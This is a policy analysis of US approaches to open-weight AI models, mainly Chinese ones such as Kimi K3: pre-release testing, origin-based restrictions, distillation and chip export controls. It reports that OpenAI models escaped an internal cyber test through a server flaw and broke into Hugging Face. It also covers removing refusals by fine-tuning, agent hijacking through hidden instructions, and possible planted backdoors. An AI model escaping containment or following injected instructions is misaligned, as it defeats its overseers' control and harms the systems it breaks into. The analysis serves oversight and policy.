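The FRONTIER Act gives these risks a legal definition. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition excludes information already available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse dangerous information just by showing that an earlier AI model also provides it. This partly addresses the problem of small steps, in which each release becomes the baseline for the next. However, the clause on weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a free model's help is publicly available.

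Testing an open-weight model only as the developer ships it would be too weak. The shipped version may refuse to write an attack program, but a user with the weights can train the refusals away. Testers would have to remove the refusals too, fine-tune the model on relevant material and measure what the result can do. They would also need to connect it to good tools. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model act as an agent. A model tested with a poor harness could pass, then become dangerous when someone builds a better one.

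The proposals mostly do not address this. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because its examples of a "substantial modification" include releasing a model's weights. If the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a new report. A company that first sold access to a model and published the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3, could not automatically rely on its first report. But the bill does not explicitly require assessors to test a version with its refusals removed.

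Developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, so testing every later version of a model is impossible. A workable rule would probably require testing the original model under heavy modification, with a new test only when someone adds substantial capability. Under that rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need its own test because Moonshot made it by training K3 much further, but a hospital's version of K3 trained to summarise patient notes would not.

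The difference between open and closed models is greatest when a test goes badly, or when someone finds a problem after the test:

| Problem | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find a dangerous capability before release | The developer can add filters, admit only vetted customers, or hold the model back | The developer can retrain the model, sell access without publishing the weights, or hold the model back |
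| Someone defeats the safeguards after release | The developer can update the safeguards for every user | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
| Testers find a dangerous capability after release | The developer can withdraw the model | Hosts can stop offering the model, but private copies remain |

Continued testing, which Just Security relies on to catch what the first test missed, therefore protects people much less when the weights are public. A mistaken pass might expose people for weeks if the model is closed, but permanently if it is open. Testers would have good reason to demand a wider safety margin before a developer publishes the weights, so a rule worded the same for both kinds of model would in practice be stricter on open ones. Amodei hopes that new training methods will narrow the difference, and cites research on modular training by Anthropic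 and the company AE Studio.

Testing can itself cause harm. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cyber test for which the company had reduced their refusals. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), they got out through a flaw in a server that supplied software to the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. A government that required such tests would have to set standards for containing them. The FRONTIER Act at least requires the largest developers' auditors to assess risks from internal use as well as from release.

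### What the US government already does

The United States has a voluntary testing programme, and the government has used other powers to control releases. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to develop a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency uses this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licence or approval requirement, and the test does not cover biological risk or loss of control.

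Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic called the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

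OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Nobody can show that OpenAI would have refused if the government had not acted against Anthropic, but the company had little reason to refuse when Anthropic had just lost its two best models.

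The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how it treats open weights.

These events support the argument for testing by showing that a government can delay a frontier release for a few weeks and then let it proceed. But both known interventions concerned closed models from American companies, while K3's weights came out on schedule. The events also count against testing, because they show how an administration could use a testing power to favour friends or punish critics. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review, and any rule that lets officials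 fail a model would need similar protections.

### Developers who refuse

The most serious objection is that a foreign developer can ignore an American test. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would heed a US standards body. Just Security replies that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit their models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. That makes it harder for Beijing to call an American requirement unfair. But China's review covers political and other content, and it gives Chinese companies no reason to comply with a US test.

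Moonshot's incentive to take the test would have to come from the American market. If American hosts and businesses could use only models that had passed, refusing the test would cost Moonshot sales and licence income. That might persuade a company with many American customers, but not one that had few or that published weights for prestige.

Even then, a developer could publish an untested model for the rest of the world, and American criminals could download it. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models does nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. By the same reasoning, denying those businesses an untested model does little to stop attackers. But a test, unlike a ban, gives the developer a reason to fix the model and a way into the market.

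If a developer refuses testing before release, the government can still test the model once its weights are published, as anyone can. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has already done a preliminary analysis of K3, according to Just Security. Testing at that point is too late to stop the release, but the results can help hosts decide what to block and software companies decide what to defend against.

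### Exempt models and the cost of testing

Testing only models above a capability threshold misses dangerous models below it. This matters especially for open-weight models, because their developers tend to trail the frontier. If Hassabis's standards body raised its benchmarks whenever the best models improved, a model that required testing one year could be exempt the next without having become any safer. Regulators can avoid this by tying the threshold to a dangerous ability, as the June order does for cyber capability, and leaving it there until defences improve. Where to set the threshold is still disputed.

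Some critics think the rule would mainly protect the companies proposing it. White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers testing defensible in principle but notes that a rich laboratory can afford it more easily than a small open-source team. The firm thinks the right answer is to exempt less capable models, as long as AI companies do not set the threshold alone.

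The exemption helps a university or a start-up with a modest model, but not a smaller company that reaches the frontier. That company would have to pay for the test and wait for the result. If it planned to publish weights, it would also be more likely to fail than a competitor with an equally capable closed model, which could add filters and start selling. Public funding for tests would remove the expense, but not the wait or the greater risk of failing.

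Who controls the testers also matters. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money and help write the first tests, though independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board. The FRONTIER Act instead requires auditors to show they are independent of the AI industry. That seems safer, because a body that depends on a few closed developers for money and expertise would have trouble convincing anyone that it had failed a competitor's open model on the merits.

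A strict pass mark could also deprive defenders of useful tools. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. Testers who looked only for dangerous cyber skills might have kept such a model out of the American market. The FRONTIER Act allows for this concern because its standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the result then depends much more on judgement than on a test score.

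### Bringing China into the testing

Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because a biological weapon made with AI would harm China too. A Just Security article proposes a neutral international testing agency whose results every government would accept, and suggests that the United States invite China to help design it at the talks planned for September.

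The talks have produced much less than that. After President Trump and President Xi met in the United States in September 2026, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

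None of these announcements commits either country to test models before release, share test results or withhold the weights of models that fail. The incident channel could still be useful if one government discovers a dangerous capability in a model that people in both countries have already downloaded. To prevent such a release, the governments would have to exchange information while the developer still had the only copy. A narrow agreement on biological risk might be the easiest first step, since neither government would have to disclose its military uses of AI or accept the other's rules on political content.

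## The case for restricting models by country of origin

Some American officials and analysts want rules aimed specifically at Chinese models because they distrust the companies that make them and the government those companies answer to. Capability tests cannot settle that concern. These officials and analysts would treat a model from Beijing differently from one made in Seattle even if both were equally good at finding software flaws.

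Supporters of restricting models by country of origin fear hidden sabotage, political bias and commercial dependence, and they often treat evidence of one as evidence of all three. The evidence is fairly good for bias and mixed for dependence. None of the published tests shows deliberate sabotage.

### From testing to restriction

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, makes the fullest case. It proposes that the United States test Chinese models and publish the results, use the tests to write standards for a trustworthy model, and then restrict particular developers, models or uses. It opposes an immediate ban because a ban would come too late for existing copies and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

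Any model that met the standards would count as safe, regardless of its country of origin. Just Security writes, however, that no Chinese model would come close to passing on current evidence.

The article also concedes that running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps data out of China and gives Beijing no API to manipulate. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, and two House committees that investigated the company accept that this greatly reduces the risk to user data.

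However, any political bias, tendency to write insecure code or vulnerability to manipulation that a model acquires in training is in its weights, so it remains when users run the model on their own machines. A hidden backdoor would remain too. Users also still depend on the developer for the next version.

### Security flaws

The strongest measurements concern agent hijacking, in which an AI agent reading email or documents for a user follows instructions an attacker has hidden there instead of the user's. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing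 emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, which would fit a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent would want to know which.

A later test gave a different result for a model from another Chinese developer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks and picked the most effective one for each model, malicious task and hiding place. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

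CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second comparison covered only one malicious task. Its results also aren't fully comparable, because the American models ran with the filters their developers add, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers.

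The two evaluations suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor proxy for its vulnerability to hijacking. A rule based on DeepSeek's results would have excluded GLM-5.2 for a weakness that it showed much less. GLM-5.2 did worse than American models in other areas, such as answering sensitive biological questions, so its hijacking result does not show that it is safe overall. But a buyer worried about hijacking would learn more from a hijacking test than from the developer's country.

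The security company CrowdStrike found a flaw that seems more closely tied to a model's country of origin. Just Security reports that when users prompted DeepSeek-R1 on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the model became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security vulnerabilities. The increase is relative, so if 20% of programs had such flaws on ordinary topics, up to 30% would have them on sensitive ones. Because 50% is the maximum, the typical increase was presumably smaller.

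### Is there evidence of sabotage?

None of these findings shows that anyone planted a fault. DeepSeek's models may be easy to hijack because the company spent less on security. CrowdStrike's result looks more suspicious because the flaws are tied to political topics. But training a model to avoid a subject could also unintentionally worsen its work on that subject, and a saboteur would probably choose a less noticeable trigger.

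Supporters of restrictions disagree about whether tests could find sabotage. Just Security lists backdoors among the things evaluators can measure, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China find in a November report that the models' security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

If the committees are right, no test could prove a model free of sabotage, and the developer's home country would itself be a reason for caution. The Commerce Department reasoned this way when it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, relying on Russia's legal power over the company regardless of how well the product worked. The parallel is imperfect because antivirus software keeps receiving updates from its maker. A developer cannot change weights that have already been downloaded, so any sabotage would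 have to be in the original file.

Unproven suspicion may justify keeping a model out of a weapons system, where a failure could be disastrous and the Pentagon can afford an alternative. It is a much weaker reason to stop a shop from using the same model to sort customer complaints. Just Security argues that this distinction is hard to maintain, because code written for a startup may later reach a defence contractor. Requirements to check and trace code would address that problem more directly than a ban on the model, though they would not catch everything.

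### Political bias

In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Just Security, CAISI has since found that each new Chinese model aligns more closely with these narratives, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. Locally hosted Chinese models may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled.

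Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 also distorts facts about the Baltic states, so the problem extends beyond subjects directly about China. Just Security gives no count of questions or errors, so it is unclear how common these distortions are.

Country of origin is a better guide to political bias than to hijacking risk. China's mandatory review of models covers political content, and American developers face no equivalent. But CAISI measured what the models wrote, not whether readers believed it. The harm also depends on how a model is used, since a biased model could mislead many people through a search engine or a history tutor but has little opportunity to do so when summarising Airbnb's support calls.

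### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The House committees mainly argue for acting early. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recall that the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 about equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. According to Sharma, the cost rose from an initial $1.9 billion to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

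Sharma thinks China gained influence through Huawei because other countries had built their networks around the company and then had to return to it as a supplier. In Sharma's view, Washington has drawn the wrong lesson from this. Officials feared espionage, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy.

In Sharma's view, the comparison fails if it covers only the weights, which users can copy and keep. It fits much better if it includes the chips, cloud services and training courses that come with them. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

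The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, similarly argues (2026) that widespread use of Chinese systems would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". At a CNAS event the same month, one speaker warned of a "Huawei model on steroids" in developing countries, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

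Evidence from American companies shows wide use but, so far, mostly shallow dependence. IANS gives these figures from the House investigation:

- Airbnb's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimates that replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, would take six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
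- The public learned that Anysphere had built Composer 2, the flagship model of its coding platform Cursor, on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the base.

DoorDash has a reason to play down its dependence when Congress is asking, but six months for the hardest case is still much shorter than the years that carriers have spent removing Huawei equipment. Airbnb and DoorDash have also paid the Chinese developers nothing. The Cursor case supports a different worry, that a customer may depend on a Chinese model without knowing it.

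Sharma, too, calls today's dependence on Chinese models shallow, since a government ministry can still move to an American model within months. That could change if tools and trained engineers build up around them faster than users can switch. Access to later models would then matter more, and Moonshot or Beijing could restrict it.

This is a good argument for having alternatives but a weaker one for a ban, because an American ban would not stop Egypt or Malaysia from adopting Chinese models. Sharma argues that the United States should instead offer open models, computing power and financing on terms other countries can accept. The House committees also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, but they would combine it with restrictions.

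### What Washington has adopted

Congress has restricted the government's use of Chinese AI but not ordinary commercial use. Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, its affiliate High Flyer, or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers contractors, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

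*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two 2026 proposals that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act would extend the prohibition to all federal agencies and to software built on restricted models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and would also cover models substantially derived from theirs. The Senate version had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The overall defence package was still a bill on December 8 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

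The House committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, as one of 12 recommendations (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Cursor's customers would have learned about Composer 2 from such a list. Another bill, which was advancing in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

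The administration has twice considered commercial restrictions and dropped them both times. In 2025 officials discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches, and using supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. Colleagues who opposed regulation stopped all four proposals, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

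Kimi K3 revived the discussion in July 2026, after some of those opponents had left. Senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. They shelved these ideas after objections from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

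By November, officials were discussing disclosure instead. Three people told Reuters that companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, republished by The Jerusalem Post). Just Security considers labels meaningless without published evaluations. Customers wouldn't learn from a label whether Qwen is easy to hijack, though Airbnb might drop the model out of embarrassment.

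| Measure | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek and other covered AI (section 1532) | Law since December 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
| Wider Pentagon ban (section 1651) | Senate proposal; no 2027 defence act yet on December 8 | Zhou |
| Ban across federal agencies (China FIREWALL Act) | Introduced October 1; still a proposal in mid-October | Zhou |
| Bar on federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | Committee recommendation, November 20 | Smalley |
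| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion on November 18 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Liability for American hosts | Dropped in 2025; reportedly considered again by September 2026 | Axios, Sharma |
| Sanctions or new Entity List entries | Considered in summer 2026; no punitive action by November 18 | The Jerusalem Post |

Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, is already on the Entity List. It published GLM-5.3's weights anyway, which shows that a listing does not prevent a release.

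### Whom an origin rule would reach

A recent case supports Amodei's objection that barring American businesses from using a model does little to stop attackers. The House committees cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No American procurement rule would have stopped that attacker. Supporters of such rules can fairly answer that they exist to protect the government's own systems, but then criminal misuse needs a separate remedy.

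A rule based on country of origin would cover Kimi but leave out models with similar abilities from elsewhere, such as Amazon's Ergo. That distinction makes little sense if the concern is that criminals can use capable weights, but it is reasonable if the concern is Chinese government influence over the developer.

Defining a Chinese model is difficult too. Section 1651 would count a model as a derivative if its weights or training outputs came substantially from a restricted model through further training, distillation, merging or compression. That should cover Composer 2, although an American company sells it. It might also cover Thinking Machines' Inkling, because its training data included Kimi outputs, depending on how officials read "substantially". Companies could escape a narrower definition by renaming a Chinese model, but a broader one would penalise American developers for using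 Chinese models to generate training data.

### Who asked for restrictions

David Sacks has accused Anthropic and other companies of using safety concerns to protect their business. In July, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told The New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

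The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models also comes from The New York Times. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises an early version of the claim, in which both companies lobbied privately even though OpenAI had signed the July letter defending open weights. A later Times article drew on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. The Decoder's summaries do not attribute the lobbying claim to a named witness or document. They also mention that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

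An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. This account makes the claim more plausible, but the source named no company and may also have spoken to the Times.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly asked for a ban. "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness," an OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The spokesperson called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, but Axios reported that Dario Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. Private lobbying for a general ban would contradict both companies' statements, but lobbying for narrower limits on Chinese developers would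 not.

The government has openly mixed safety with trade promotion. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This framing gives foreign governments an easy reason to dismiss the measurements, even if they are accurate. Just Security proposes testing jointly with allies, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, and publishing results within days. Running the same tests on American open-weight models such as Ergo and publishing those results too would help even more.

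## The case for acting on chips and distillation instead of weights

Some people who worry about Chinese AI think governments should leave published weights alone and instead control what developers need to make a strong model, which in practice means advanced chips and the outputs of stronger models. A government can still withhold these before a release, but it can do little about a file that thousands of people have copied. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

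Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build stronger models than the United States without American hardware. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, partly makes up for the shortage, so Amodei wants to restrict both chips and distillation. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military, which rules on published weights would not cover.

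The White House took a similar position in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, defended open models and legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

### How distillation works

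A developer first trains a base model on trillions of tokens of text. This is pre-training, and it gives the model broad knowledge but not much skill at long tasks such as repairing a large program. Distillation usually helps with the next stage, post-training, which turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects prompts for a skill it wants, such as several thousand faulty programs to repair.
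2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the developer records that too.
3. It throws away bad answers, for example repairs that fail the program's tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token.
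5. It tests the student, finds what it still does badly, and collects more answers on those tasks.

The saving comes mostly from skipping trial and error. Suppose a student model learning alone would need about 200 attempts at a hard problem to produce one good example. A teacher that succeeds half the time would need about two. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes this as turning expensive discovery into a cheaper learning problem.

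Distillation can use a small amount of data compared with a full training set. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. For illustration, if each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2% of a 20-trillion-token training set, the size a Moonshot executive mentioned when describing the company's methods.

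Distillation alone is unlikely to close the gap with the teacher. Training can start only once the teacher is available, the student learns only from answers to the prompts its developer sends, and it needs a strong base model to make use of those answers. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them. A developer can go further on particular tasks by combining several teachers with its own training, so a student that beats its teacher on one benchmark does not show that distillation alone can close the gap.

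### What is known about Kimi K3

On July 22, six days after K3's launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, reportedly through Thailand. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers soon pointed to this lack of evidence too, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead.

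Moonshot AI had denied rumours of distillation the day before Kratsios spoke. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said K3's gains came from original architectural changes, not from copying existing models. After the accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xia wrote that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so training a frontier model by distillation in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). China's Commerce Ministry also cited the short interval between Chinese and American releases (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

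Xia's dates are wrong. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on July 1, after the export controls, but customers had already been using the model before the Commerce Department's order of June 12, at least 34 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could not have pre-trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on Fable 5's outputs in that time, but it might have used them in the last stage of training. Some distillation is therefore possible, but Fable 5 is unlikely to explain most of what K3 can do.

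In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and that distillation was the core of AI development at six Chinese companies. The passage on Moonshot lists the American models involved but includes no logs, sample outputs or estimate of how much distillation improved K3.

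The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The discrepancy may be careless editing, and the agencies may have good classified evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory alone as proof.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi writes that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable 5, is "clearly part of the story" behind K3's performance but nowhere near all of it. Zvi notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fit the earlier trend for Chinese models. That is evidence against a sudden jump from distilling Fable 5, though earlier distillation may have contributed to the trend. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who publicly criticised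 K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

The chip accusation has had less public scrutiny. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with the White House's account. The legal question depends largely on whether Moonshot bought chips or rented time on someone else's. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote in June that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to another country. The rules were less clear about a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold access to them.

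Moonshot probably trained on some Claude outputs at some point. The public evidence does not establish whether Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3, how much they helped if they were, or whether K3 depended on illegally obtained chips.

### Anthropic's countermeasures

American developers can make distillation harder without any new law. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the student model how to reach an answer.

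Anthropic's estimate covers only Claude, and a distiller can move to another company's model or choose its prompts more carefully. A 90% cut in data may also reduce the student's progress by much less than 90%, since the student probably learns more from the first examples of a skill than from later ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures from Anthropic and the US agencies do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

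If distillation is the core of Chinese development, and other American companies adopt similar defences, the next generation of Chinese models should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to test this, because Moonshot launched it 11 days after Anthropic's announcement and may have collected any training data earlier.

Some defences could also harm ordinary customers. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so a company that Anthropic or OpenAI wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

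### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department has since tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not import. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account by a law firm, sets out the main parts:

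- **Data centres with Chinese customers.** Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule applies worldwide.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.
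- **Five more countries.** Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also requires a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters or parent.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia processors to train Large 4. The rule should therefore cover most attempts to train a near-frontier model in one rented data centre, without affecting smaller customers.

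Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but fairly easy for running a finished one, since each site could answer requests separately. The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows about its customers, and shell companies could hide who they are.

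The same rule removed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, as part of a regulation the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. The classification never covered published weights, so removing it changes nothing for K3. Still, the government tightened control of chips while giving up a control on weights.

US policy on selling chips directly to China has been less strict. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. Amodei opposes such sales altogether. If Chinese companies can import enough chips under licence, controls on renting them abroad will achieve much less.

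### Do compute limits slow open releases?

Chip controls appear to have hindered Chinese developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after it launched K3, which shows that it had little spare computing capacity. In several speeches this year, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described the company's strategy as getting the most intelligence out of limited resources. His description is consistent with a chip shortage, but it does not establish how large the shortage is or how much of it comes from export controls.

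A shortage of chips also gives companies a reason to use them more efficiently. Moonshot says K3's design scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. Huang Zhenxin says a new training method gets the effect of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion, which would halve the computing power needed for the same performance. These are the company's own figures. Companies with plenty of chips would want the same savings, and American developers can use one of K3's main techniques on their larger supply of chips because Moonshot published it in March. Efficiency can make up for a shortage for a while, but it gives Moonshot a lasting advantage only if competitors fail to copy it.

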